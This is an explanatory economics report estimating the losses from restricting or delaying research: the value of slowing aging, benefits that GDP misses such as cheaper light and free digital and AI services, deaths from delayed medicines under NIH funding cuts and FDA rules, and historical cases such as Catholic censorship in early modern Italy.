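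Progress against a single disease adds fewer years than people often expect, because patients who survive it soon face another. Goldman, Cutler and colleagues (2013), in *Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging*, compared such progress with slowing aging, which would lower the risk of many diseases at once. They used a simulation of the health and spending of Americans over 50. With no special advance, a person aged 51 in 2030 could expect another 35.8 years. Reducing new cases of heart disease by a quarter raised this to 36.6 years, and doing the same for cancer raised it to 36.9. Slower aging raised it to 38.0, a gain of 2.2 years, mostly in good health. At $100,000 per QALY, Goldman and colleagues valued the gain at $7.1 trillion over fifty years.

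Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) extended Murphy and Topel's method in *The economic value of targeting aging* and obtained far larger figures. They set the average value of a statistical life at $11.5 million and estimated what people would pay for longer or healthier lives. At age 40, an extra year of life expectancy is worth about $199,000 if health keeps declining at the usual rate, and $334,000 if it comes from slower aging. An extra year of good health with no increase in lifespan is worth at least $430,000. A restriction that blocked treatments for arthritis or depression could therefore cause large losses even if it shortened nobody's life.

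Scott and colleagues estimate that slowing aging enough to add one year of life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion to the United States. Of this, $29.7 trillion would go to people alive in 2017 and $7.9 trillion to those not yet born. Ten extra years would be worth $367 trillion.

The $37.6 trillion total is hard to reconcile with the individual values in the same paper. The lowest, for a newborn, is $178,700, and even at that value the total for 325 million Americans would be $58 trillion. A rough check using Murphy and Topel's results supports the $37.6 trillion figure. Death rates rise by about 10% with each year of age, so cutting all death rates by 10% has about the same effect as making everyone a year younger, and adds about a year to life expectancy. Murphy and Topel value such a cut at $18.5 trillion. Raising their value of a life from $6.3 million to $11.5 million brings this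 to $34 trillion.

| Study | Gain for the United States | Value placed on life | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and Topel | 1% fewer cancer deaths | $6.3 million per life | $0.5 trillion |
| Murphy and Topel | 10% lower death rates from all causes | $6.3 million per life | $18.5 trillion |
| Goldman and colleagues | 2.2 more years at age 51 | $100,000 per QALY | $7.1 trillion |
| Scott and colleagues | 1 more year at birth | $11.5 million per life | $37.6 trillion |
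| Scott and colleagues | 10 more years at birth | $11.5 million per life | $367 trillion |

Scott and colleagues value a gain of two years at $75 trillion, more than ten times what Goldman and colleagues found for 2.2 years. When Scott and colleagues counted only people over 50 and adjusted for the different discount rates and values of life, they got $21 trillion. They attribute the remaining gap to timing, since Goldman and colleagues phase in slower aging over twenty years. So most of the disagreement comes from how to value the gain and whom to count, and little from biology.

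In *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a later study of several countries, Scott, Ashwin and colleagues (2023) estimated that slowing aging enough to add one year of life expectancy is worth 4% to 5% of GDP every year. The American total of $37.6 trillion equals about $752 billion a year at 2% interest, or 3.5% of 2019 GDP, so the two results are fairly close.

### Objections to the estimates

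The largest totals are hard to believe. The $367 trillion for ten extra years of life is about seventeen times American GDP in 2019, though spread over time it comes to about a third of GDP a year. The value of a statistical life is estimated from the choices of workers who accept risks of around 1 in 10,000, and those choices are little evidence of what they would give up for another decade of life. In Scott and colleagues' model, a 40-year-old would pay about $3.1 million for the ten years, which is more than most people will earn in the rest of their careers. This is possible because the model also includes the value of free time. The method is therefore more reliable for a 1% fall in cancer deaths than for ten extra years, let alone for the life expectancy of 1,400 years that the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes in one analysis.

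Willingness to pay also gives more weight to the rich. Murphy and Topel estimate that the value of a year of life rises by more than 1.33% when income rises by 1%. If that held at all incomes, a year of life for someone with a tenth of the average American income would count for less than 5% as much as a year for someone with the average income. A restriction that delayed a malaria vaccine would then seem to do very little harm compared with one that delayed a drug for wealthy retirees. Analysts can avoid this by using one value for everyone, as Goldman and colleagues do, or by counting years of life without converting them into money.

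Even a valuable treatment may not reach everyone. *Aging is not a disease*, a 2026 critique, cites evidence that income strongly affects who dies of age-related diseases and who can afford care. Scott and colleagues accept that an expensive treatment would create serious access problems, and that society would receive the full value only if most people could get the treatment.

Longer lives also mean more years of pensions and health care. Goldman and colleagues estimate that slower aging would add nearly $420 billion to annual government spending on older Americans by 2060. About 70% of this would go to health care, which uses doctors' time and other resources. Most of the rest would go to pensions, which move money from taxpayers to retirees and are not in themselves a loss to society. In their simulation, gradually raising the eligibility age for public health insurance from 65 to 68,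 and the pension age from 67 to 68, more than covered the extra cost. Healthier people might accept later retirement more readily.

Effects on government budgets are a poor measure of the total value. Felizzi (2026), in *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value*, modelled treatments that slow aging from age 50. In the most optimistic scenario, the treatments saved up to 131,608 Swiss francs in health care per person over 40 years, and each person would have been willing to pay up to 3.2 million francs for the benefits. The savings were about 4% of what the treatment was worth to the patient. Felizzi works for a biotechnology company, and the model assumes that the treatments succeed.

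### The state of aging research

No one yet knows whether human aging can be slowed. Goldman and colleagues cite drugs and genetic changes that have extended the lives of laboratory animals, but their estimate leaves out the cost of the research and its chance of success.

Scott and colleagues applied their model to metformin, a common diabetes drug, using a study of 41,204 older men with diabetes. If everyone benefited as those men appeared to, treatment from age 75 would raise life expectancy at birth by 2.9 years. But the men were not a random sample of the population, and Scott and colleagues say the effect still needs to be confirmed in large trials. If people without diabetes gained only a tenth as much, the treatment would be worth only about a tenth as much to them.

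In 2026 researchers were still working out which drugs were worth testing in long trials. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, a review from that year, suggests giving healthy middle-aged adults metformin, low-dose rapamycin (a drug that prevents organ rejection) or a newer kind of diabetes drug for one year. Researchers would then check whether any of them changed the blood in the same way as drugs that lengthen the lives of mice. A promising result would justify a longer trial in people, perhaps alongside one in dogs or marmosets. British public spending on research to improve aging equals 0.049% of the estimated yearly cost of aging, according to *The longevity dividend*, an article from 2026.

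Recent death rates show little sign of a breakthrough. Mehta, Polizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The US life expectancy rebound*, report that American life expectancy reached a record 79.0 years in 2024. However, death rates from most causes had only returned to about their pre-pandemic levels of 2019. Scott and colleagues valued an extra year of life expectancy from a baseline of 78.9 years, so almost none of that gain has occurred. An analyst who assumed that mortality would keep falling as quickly as it did in the 1970s would probably overstate the value lost by restricting research.

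### The cost of a one-year delay

If a treatment that slows aging arrives a year late, society loses roughly one year's interest on its total value, because a population of about the same size and age still receives nearly all of the benefit. For a gain worth $37.6 trillion at a discount rate of 2%, that is $752 billion. For Murphy and Topel's 1% fall in cancer deaths, the same calculation at 3.5% gives about $17 billion.

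The loss also depends on whether the treatment would ever have arrived. If p is the chance that it would, W is its total value and t is the number of years until it would be ready, then

expected cost of a one-year delay ≈ p × r × W / (1 + r)^t

Nobody has a reliable estimate of p for slower aging. The table uses 10% as an illustration and adds one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Expected cost of a one-year delay |
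|---|---|
| The treatment is certain and ready now | $752 billion |
| It has a 10% chance of success | $75 billion |
| It would also be twenty years away | $51 billion |
| Extra care would also absorb 36% of its value | $32 billion |

A restriction could also reduce the chance of success. If it lowered that chance from 10% to 8%, with the other assumptions in the last row unchanged, the expected loss would be about $324 billion, ten times the loss from the delay. The lower chance of success removes 20% of the treatment's expected value, while a one-year delay at a 2% discount rate removes 2%. For uncertain breakthroughs, the loss from a restriction therefore depends much more on whether it breaks up research teams or closes off promising approaches than on whether it makes researchers wait a year.

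## Benefits that GDP does not record

GDP leaves out the value of longer lives and much of the gain when a product improves or is free to use, so estimates based on GDP understate what people lose when innovation slows. Correcting for better products raises the estimated loss by roughly a tenth to a third, and counting longer lives as well can bring the increase to about 80%. However, GDP also leaves out many harms of innovation, and people may value some products highly only because everyone else uses them.

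### The price of light

Statisticians subtract inflation from the growth in spending, so overstating inflation understates real growth. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) tested whether inflation had been overstated by tracing the price of light instead of the prices of lamps and fuel. He burned firewood and sesame oil, measured the light they gave, and worked out how much labour each source had required. The table uses his figures as reported in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*.

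| Source of light | Light from 60 hours of work, in hours of one modern bulb |
|---|---|
| Prehistoric wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles, 18th century | about 10 hours |
| Carbon filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten filament bulb, 1920 | 5 months |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

An ordinary price index misses most of the fall in the price of light. If $1 of lamp oil gives a certain amount of light, and $1 of electricity later gives ten times as much, the price of light has fallen by 90%. A statistician who tracks the price of oil until households switch, and the price of electricity afterwards, records none of that fall. Three such switches would hide a thousandfold fall. Nordhaus found that traditional indexes overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800.

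The effect on total income is much smaller, because light is a small part of household spending. According to econlife's *The light side of economic growth* (2018), a middle-class urban household spent about 4% of its income on light in 1800 and less than 1% in the 1990s. At those shares, the error for light alone lowers measured real growth by 0.04 to 0.15 percentage points a year. Light is also an extreme case, since few other goods have changed so completely.

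The history of lighting shows how badly people can underestimate a technology in advance. As light became cheaper, people found far more uses for it. Fouquet and Pearson's *Seven centuries of energy services* reports that by 2000 light in the United Kingdom cost less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 price, and each person used 6,500 times as much. An analyst in 1800 might have missed this growth by reasoning that even free light could save a household only 4% of its income.

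### Free digital services

A free service adds little to GDP, however much its users value it. To estimate that value, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered each of a sample of American Facebook users a single sum, between $1 and $1,000, to give up the site for a month. They carried out the choices of 1 in 200 participants, picked at random, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off the site. The share who refused at each price forms a demand curve, and the median value is the sum that half would accept. That median was $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, a difference that could be due to chance.

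A larger survey, with nearly 65,000 answers, asked about giving up a whole category of services for a year. The choices in this survey were hypothetical.

| Category | Median value per year, 2016 | Median value per year, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 |

The largest values are not credible as measures of the value lost to a restriction. In Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), an economist commenting on the results doubts that search engines are worth over $17,000 a year. The one-year changes are even harder to believe. The medians for the survey's eight categories rose by a total of about $6,600, or roughly 11% of American GDP per person.

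Another exercise by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives a much lower value for search engines. People repeatedly chose the best and worst options from lists that mixed lost services with cuts in pay. On average, they rated a year without search engines as worse than earning $500 less but better than earning $1,000 less. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, especially when their jobs depend on it. If a restriction keeps a product off the market, nobody has come to depend on it, so the lower value is probably the better guide to the loss.

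The value people place on digital goods also depends on circumstances. *Valuation of Digital Goods During the Coronavirus Outbreak in the United States* (Wang and Jamison, 2021) found values about five times as high as those from 2016 and 2017.

The newest estimates cover AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, found that the average American user wanted $98 in July 2025, and $124.50 in March 2026, to go without them for a month. Multiplying the later figure by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. The total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, according to Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*. That is about 0.6% of American GDP, and far more than the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid for such services in 2025.

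Most of this value comes from a minority of users. The median user in March 2026 wanted only about $11 a month to give up the services, and if everyone valued them at that level, the total would be $16 billion. But 12% refused even $500, the highest offer, and the calculation counts the value to each of these users as no more than that. The answers were also hypothetical.

Brynjolfsson (2025) describes GDP-B, a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to ordinary growth. Only the yearly increase in these benefits counts toward growth. The value of AI services rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, which would add about 0.2 percentage points to growth.

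### Growth missed when new products replace old ones

Statistics can also miss improvements in products that people pay for. More than 3% of the items in the US consumer price index leave the market each month. When another producer's product replaces an item, statisticians often assume that its price changed as much as the prices of surviving products. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues argue in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2018) that this overstates inflation, because a new product usually succeeds by being better or cheaper.

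In one example, 80% of products stay the same and their prices rise by 4%. Existing producers improve another 10%, and new producers replace the last 10% with better products. Prices in both of these groups fall by 6% after adjusting for quality. True inflation is 2%, but statisticians who ignore the replaced products calculate 2.9%. If total spending grows by 4%, they report real growth of 1.1% instead of 2%.

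Aghion and colleagues could not observe quality directly, so they inferred it from the market share that surviving producers lost:

missing growth = log(S₀ / S₁) / (E − 1)

S₀ and S₁ are the survivors' market shares before and after, and E measures how readily customers switch between products. If the survivors' share shrinks by 1% and E is 3, about 0.5 percentage points of growth are missing. When E is higher, a small improvement can win a large share, so the same loss of share implies less missing growth.

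"Missing Growth from Creative Destruction" used the number of employees at each American workplace to estimate market shares, and found that official figures missed 0.54 percentage points of productivity growth a year between 1983 and 2013. Measured growth was 1.87% a year, so true growth was 2.41% by this estimate. The result depends on E, the elasticity of substitution between products. Making E − 1 a quarter higher or lower changes the missing growth to 0.43 or 0.72 points. The missing growth falls to 0.23 points if the calculation counts new workplaces as soon as they open instead of five years later.

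Not all of this missing growth depends on research. Hotels, restaurants and shops account for 62% of it, perhaps because national chains opened branches in new places, while manufacturing accounts for only 2%. Some chains surely relied on new technology to expand, but many could keep opening branches under a ban on research. Without hotels, restaurants and shops, the missing growth is about 0.21 percentage points a year.

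### One measure of welfare

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy in a single measure. They imagine a person who will live as a random member of a country's population, and who does not know whether they will be rich or poor, or how long they will live. They then ask what fraction of American consumption, λ, would make life in the United States exactly as attractive as life in another country. In a simplified version without discounting or growth, the answer for France is

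log λ = [(e_F − e_U) / e_U] × u_F + log(c_F / c_U) + [v(l_F) − v(l_U)] − ½(s_F² − s_U²)

The subscripts F and U stand for France and the United States. The symbol e is life expectancy, u is the value of a year of life, c is average consumption, v(l) is the value of leisure, and s is inequality, measured as the spread of consumption on a logarithmic scale. Inequality lowers welfare because an extra dollar does less good for a rich person than for a poor one.

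In 2005, French GDP per person was 67% of the American level. But French people lived almost three years longer, worked about 40% fewer hours per person, and had more equal incomes. French welfare was 92% of the American level on a measure that accounts for these differences and for inequality in leisure.

Comparing one country at two dates with the same method gives a growth rate. Jones and Klenow find the following for the United States between 1984 and 2006.

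| Component | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 2.11 |
| Longer lives | +0.89 |
| Larger share of income consumed | +0.51 |
| Less leisure | −0.10 |
| More unequal consumption | −0.24 |
| More unequal leisure | −0.08 |
| Growth in welfare | 3.09 |

Longer lives account for most of the difference between income and welfare. This contribution depends on the value placed on a life, which Jones and Klenow set at $6 million for an American aged 40. Their measure of welfare leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom.

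### Harms that GDP does not record

GDP does not subtract the harm done by pollution or accidents, and Nguyen notes that spending on repairs and cleanup can raise it. Innovation causes some of these harms and removes others. Whalers killed sperm whales to make bright, clean candles, and according to the BBC, gas and kerosene lamps saved the species from extinction.

A product can also harm people who don't use it, which makes it seem more valuable than it is. Suppose a student would want $50 to leave a social network while her friends stay, because she would miss their plans, but would pay $20 for everyone to leave together. An ordinary choice experiment would record a benefit of $50, although she would be $20 better off if the network did not exist.

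Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured the value of TikTok and Instagram in experiments with college students, using real incentives. Both platforms had positive value on the standard measure, but negative value once the researchers included the harm to non-users. Many active users would have preferred the platforms not to exist. The result may not hold for older people, or for services such as maps, which are useful whatever other people do, but the estimate of $322 a year for social media could have the wrong sign.

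Nobody has a complete account of the benefits and harms that GDP leaves out. For rich countries in recent decades, the net correction is probably positive, mainly because people live longer. Death rates already reflect any lives that pollution has shortened, so the gain of 0.89 points in the Jones and Klenow measure accounts for those deaths, but not for illness, damage to nature or harms that have yet to occur. For a single technology, the correction can be positive or negative.

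### Effect on the cost of slower innovation

The table starts from the $36 loss in the baseline calculation of the return on research, which assumes an economy with an income of $100 and a discount rate of 5%. It then adds the corrections one at a time, assuming that research also produces all of the extra growth.

| What the estimate counts | Growth a year | Present value of one lost year |
|---|---|---|
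| Measured GDP only | 1.80% | $36 |
| Also missing growth outside hotels, restaurants and shops | 2.01% | $40 |
| Also missing growth in those industries | 2.34% | $47 |
| Also half of the gain from longer lives | 2.79% | $56 |
| Also the other half | 3.23% | $65 |

One row counts only half of the gain from longer lives because medicine accounts for about half of recent gains. If free services kept adding as much as AI services did in the year to July 2026, each total would rise by about $4. But adoption was unusually fast that year, and the estimate relies on what people said they would accept to give up those services. The correction for missing growth overlaps with Jones and Summers's allowance for overstated inflation, so an analyst should use only one of them.

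Health effects are easy to count twice. The Jones and Klenow figure and Murphy and Topel's estimate in the trillions both include many of the same extra years of life, so adding them together would inflate the loss. Deducting deaths from pollution would also count a harm twice if the measure uses actual life expectancy, which already reflects those deaths.

Adding the value of longer lives to GDP can overstate the benefit of medical care, because GDP already includes medical spending. Suppose a $10,000 operation gives a patient one more year of life, worth $200,000, and no other benefit. An analyst who adds the value of that year to the $10,000 in GDP gets $210,000. But the patient has gained only $200,000, and the operation used $10,000 of doctors' time and equipment, so the net benefit is $190,000. Jones and Klenow acknowledge that health care, food and shelter all count as consumption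 and also affect life expectancy. For health care, an analyst can avoid the error by removing medical spending from consumption before adding the value of longer lives.

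## Deaths from delayed medicines

If every new medicine reached American patients a year later, roughly 14,000 more patients would die each year, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3,500 to 19,000. Cuts to research funding take longer to cause deaths, because most of the drugs they prevent would have appeared decades later, but the deaths accumulate. Rules that require long trials can also discourage companies from developing some medicines at all.

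### From grant to patient

Gleevec, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, took about forty years to go from laboratory observation to pharmacy. In 1960, researchers in Philadelphia noticed an unusually short chromosome in patients' cancer cells. Over the next few decades, other scientists worked out that the chromosome produces a faulty protein that drives the disease, and chemists made a compound that blocks the protein. The first patients took it in 1998, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2001. Brian Druker, who developed the drug, said in Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH* that his work would have been impossible without earlier research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), including gene mapping and cloning.

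Most grants never lead to a drug. Sampat reports in *Taking Stock* that 8% of NIH grants result directly in a patent, while 31% produce an article cited in a private company's patent. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

How soon a cut in research funding would begin to cause deaths depends on how long new drugs take to reach patients. The Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH* (2025) estimates that a change in funding for laboratory research takes 12 years to have its full effect on the number of drugs ready for human trials. A successful drug then takes about seven years to go from its first trial to approval, including roughly ten months of FDA review. Patients benefit only once doctors prescribe it, which can take many more years, as it did with chemotherapy for lung cancer.

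### A smaller National Institutes of Health

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget by nearly 40%. Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat (2025) asked what would have happened if the agency had been that much smaller in the past. The NIH gives priority to the grant applications that expert reviewers score best. The economists used these scores to identify the bottom 40% of grants funded between 1980 and 2007, which they call "at-risk" grants. They searched for links between these grants and the patents on 557 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2023. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* gives most of the results.

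| Link between a drug's patents and NIH research | Share of the 557 drugs |
|---|---|
| Cite at least one NIH-funded publication | 59.4% |
| Cite at least one publication from an at-risk grant | 51.4% |
| At least a quarter of citations are to at-risk research | 11.7% |
| Acknowledge NIH funding directly | 7.1% |
| Acknowledge an at-risk grant directly | 2.5% |

The 51.4% figure does not mean that half of these drugs would have been lost. A patent may cite a paper only as background, or cite one of several papers that reported similar results. Another funder might have paid for the research, or another laboratory might have made the discovery a few years later, delaying the drug rather than preventing it.

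The measure also depends on how many papers a patent cites. If a patent cites four NIH-funded papers, and each has a 40% chance of coming from an at-risk grant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. In the study, 87% of the drugs that cite any NIH research cite at-risk research. Long citation lists would produce this result even if no single paper mattered much.

The direct links, made through grant acknowledgments, are fewer but more informative. They connect only 14 drugs to an at-risk grant, but that is 35% of the 40 drugs they connect to any NIH grant. The lowest-scoring 40% of grants contributed almost their proportional share, so reviewers' scores would have been a poor guide to which grants the NIH could cut without losing drugs. With so few drugs, however, this result could be due to chance.

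The study also misses some losses. As Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) points out, the study leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and other biologic drugs, as well as medical devices and surgical techniques. It does not trace discoveries that led to further research before anyone developed a drug, or count scientists who would have left research for lack of funding.

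### How many drugs a budget cut would prevent

The Congressional Budget Office projected the effect of a much smaller cut, a permanent 10% reduction in NIH spending on laboratory research at universities and other outside institutions. It estimated that 4.5% fewer drugs would eventually enter human trials and reach the market. The FDA would approve one fewer drug in the first decade, nine fewer in the second and 20 fewer in each later decade. Without the cut, the office expects about 44 new drugs a year.

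The projection is based partly on better evidence than patent citations, including the study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Li that linked extra NIH money to more private patents. Some research areas had received that money by luck, because of how the agency allocates its budget. The study concerned small changes in funding, and the Congressional Budget Office declined to extend its projection to cuts of 35% to 38%. If the effect grew in proportion to the cut, a 40% cut would eventually mean 18% fewer drugs, which is between the 11.7% and 51.4% in the table.

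The projection assumes that the drugs lost at the start of trials would have succeeded as often as others. Margaret Blume-Kohout's research, which the office cites, gives some reason to doubt this. Sampat reports that she found a strong effect of NIH funding on the number of drugs in early trials but no robust effect in late ones. If the extra candidates that funding produces fail more often than others, a cut would prevent fewer than 20 drugs a decade. But the projection leaves out the agency's own laboratories and its support for clinical trials, so the total loss could be larger. It also doesn't estimate how valuable the missing drugs would have been.

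### Grants and budgets since 2025

Congress rejected the 40% cut and raised the agency's 2026 budget by about 1%, to $47.2 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). For 2027, the administration asked Congress to cut the budget by $5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House’s NIH Budget Request Includes $5 Billion Reduction* (2026). A House bill would instead add $100 million, according to ACTS's *News from the Hill* (2026), and the Senate has proposed adding $500 million, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). In early December 2026, the agency was running on temporary funding that was due to expire on 11 December.

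NIH's grants have changed more than its budget. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cuts to NIH, FDA could slash drug approvals* (2025) reports that NIH had terminated 2,548 grants by June 2025. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that the number of awards fell from about 64,000 in the 2024 budget year to 56,600 in 2026, although NIH spent its full grant budget. The number probably fell partly because NIH now pays for more projects in full at the start instead of making a separate award each year.

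The 12% fall in awards therefore overstates the loss of research. Competitive awards, which include all new projects, fell by 19% in 2025 but recovered to within 2% of their 2024 level in 2026. One poor year should have little effect on the number of drugs in 2045. Interrupted trials and smaller graduate programmes, which the AAMC also reports, could do more lasting damage.

Political control could also change which research receives money. *Collins Warns Trump Admin Against NIH Funding Shakeup* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a plan under which a board that includes the White House budget director would have to approve grants unanimously. The chair of the Senate committee that oversees spending opposed the plan.

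### The cost and benefit of approval rules

Approval rules delay medicines that are close to reaching patients. Before 1962, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. A law passed that year also required them to prove that it worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) used data from before the law to predict that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without it. The actual number fell to about 16. He found no sign that the missing drugs were mainly useless ones, and estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

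Peltzman inferred a drug's value from what people paid for it once doctors had some experience with it. His estimate is too high if doctors often kept prescribing drugs that did not work, which is the problem the law was meant to solve. The number of new drugs may also have fallen for other reasons. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) found that over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain, which had looser rules, and to about a sixth in the United States. The law therefore probably caused only part of the American decline.

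Britain got many medicines first. William Wardell (1973) found that, in the decade after the law, the number of new drugs available only in Britain was nearly four times the number available only in the United States. One drug that Americans never received was practolol, a heart medicine that damaged some British patients' eyes and abdominal lining before its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s.

The gap later reversed. In 1992 the FDA began charging companies fees and using the money to hire more reviewers. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the agency took a median of 303 days to complete its first review of a new drug between 2001 and 2010, compared with 366 days at the European Medicines Agency. Of the drugs that both approved, 64% reached the American market first.

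Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, compared the benefits and harms of this faster review. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, they found that drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of no more than 56,000 years of life.

But the fees paid for faster review of the same evidence, so this does not show that weaker testing would save lives. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. An FDA reviewer working under the pre-1962 rules kept it off the American market by asking for more evidence of safety.

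Regulators also have to decide how strong the evidence must be. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a trial of a useless drug will appear to succeed. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) compares the harm from approving useless drugs with the harm from rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, total harm was lowest when the allowed chance was 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was lowest at 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the usual standard.

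The table illustrates the trade-off for 100 drugs, assuming trials large enough to detect 80% of effective drugs at the usual threshold.

| Drugs that really work | Threshold | Effective drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 2.5% | 40 | 1 |
| 50 of 100 | 25% | 49 | 13 |
| 10 of 100 | 2.5% | 8 | 2 |
| 10 of 100 | 25% | 10 | 23 |

When half the drugs work, the looser threshold adds nine effective drugs and about 11 useless ones, a tradeoff dying patients might reasonably accept. When only a tenth work, it adds two effective drugs and about 20 useless ones. Doctors would then find it hard to tell which approved drugs to use.

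### Trials that companies never start

A rule can also cause deaths by making some research unprofitable. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the date a company applies for it, which is usually before human trials begin. The company can sell the drug without competition for up to 17 years if the trials take three years, but for only two if they take 18, unless the patent is extended.

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams (2015) studied how the length of trials affects cancer research. Trials that measure survival take less time for advanced cancer than for early cancer, because patients with advanced cancer die sooner. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took three years, while one for early prostate cancer took 18. Budish and colleagues found that companies run far more trials for cancers with poor survival, and very few trials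 of drugs to prevent cancer.

Budish and colleagues used blood cancers to test whether companies might prefer to work on the deadliest cancers or find them easier to treat. Regulators often accept changes in blood cells as evidence that a blood cancer drug works, so trials can be short even when patients live for many years. Companies did not neglect the blood cancers with better survival, which suggests that they neglected other early cancers because the trials took so long.

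From this comparison, Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost a total of about 890,000 years of life because of long trials. The estimate is rough because it assumes that research on other cancers would have been as productive as research on blood cancers.

Accepting faster measures more widely would shorten trials, but such measures can be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent sudden death. In a later trial that measured survival, 7.7% of patients taking either of two of these drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo.

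### An estimate of deaths per year of delay

Data on life expectancy allow a rough estimate of how many deaths a general delay in new medicines would cause. Drugs account for about 35% of the 3.3 years of life expectancy that Americans gained between 1990 and 2015, according to Buxbaum and colleagues. That is 1.16 years over 25 years, or 0.046 years of life expectancy from each year of progress. Cutting all death rates by 10% adds about one year to life expectancy, so each year's progress in drugs lowers death rates by about 0.46%. About 3 million Americans die each year, so a reduction of that size prevents roughly 14,000 deaths a year.

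| Assumptions | Extra US deaths a year if new treatments arrive a year late |
|---|---|
| All medical progress is delayed, not only drugs | 19,000 |
| Only drugs are delayed | 14,000 |
| Half of the gain from drugs came from wider use of older ones | 7,000 |
| Progress is also half as fast as in 1990–2015 | 3,500 |

These deaths would recur every year for as long as new drugs kept arriving a year late, but would occur only once if the delay affected a single year's drugs. The worldwide loss would be larger, but simply scaling up the American figure would not give a sound estimate, because many poor countries already receive new drugs very late.

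If the delay comes from extra testing, the harm that testing prevents has to be subtracted from the loss. Philipson and colleagues found that the harm from withdrawn drugs was at most 18% to 40% of the benefit of faster access. If longer testing prevented harm in the same proportion, the net loss would be about 8,400 to 11,500 deaths a year instead of 14,000.

Longer reviews would cause deaths much sooner than a cut in research would. The Congressional Budget Office also considered a nine-month increase in FDA review times. If the increase applied to all new drugs, it would cause about 10,500 extra deaths a year almost immediately, before subtracting any harm that longer reviews prevent. The office expects that higher development costs would eventually reduce the number of new drugs by another 2%.

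A 10% cut in NIH funding would cause almost no deaths from missing drugs in its first decade. Once the number of new drugs per year had fallen by 4.5%, however, the shortfall would accumulate, and after about 22 years at that level patients would be missing a full year's worth of new drugs. If those drugs were as useful as the average, their absence would then cause about 14,000 deaths a year, and the number would keep rising until other drugs replaced them.

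## Three restrictions on research: censorship, secrecy and stem cells

The value lost to a restriction depends partly on how researchers respond to it. Economists have measured the response to Catholic censorship in Italy, to secrecy orders on American patents during the Second World War, and to the 2001 limits on US funding for embryonic stem-cell research. Each restriction also reduced work that it didn't ban. In Italy the losses grew for two centuries, while American stem-cell research recovered within about six years because scientists found private money and foreign partners. A global restriction would rule out many such alternatives, so these cases are an uncertain guide to the losses it would cause.

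### Catholic censorship in Italy

In 1559 Pope Paul IV published the first Roman Index, a list of forbidden books. The Church banned all past and future works by some authors, and particular books by others. People who kept a banned book risked excommunication and the loss of their property. Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun had pleased one pope in 1533, but the Church condemned it in 1616 and kept his works on the Index until 1846.

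*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) covers nearly 3,000 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. Blasutto and de la Croix counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues and checked who appeared on the Index of Forbidden Books. The median Italian scholar's publications fell from 93 in 1470–1539 to 27 in 1680–1749, while the median in Great Britain and Ireland rose from 77 to 137.

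At most 11% of the scholars in any period had a work on the Index, but they included many of the best known. In 1470–1539, the median censored scholar had about 13 times as many publications as the median scholar overall. By 1680–1749, the ratio had fallen to about 6. Blasutto and de la Croix think leading scholars had turned to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, a capable mathematician, gave up the subject and became an authority on church law.

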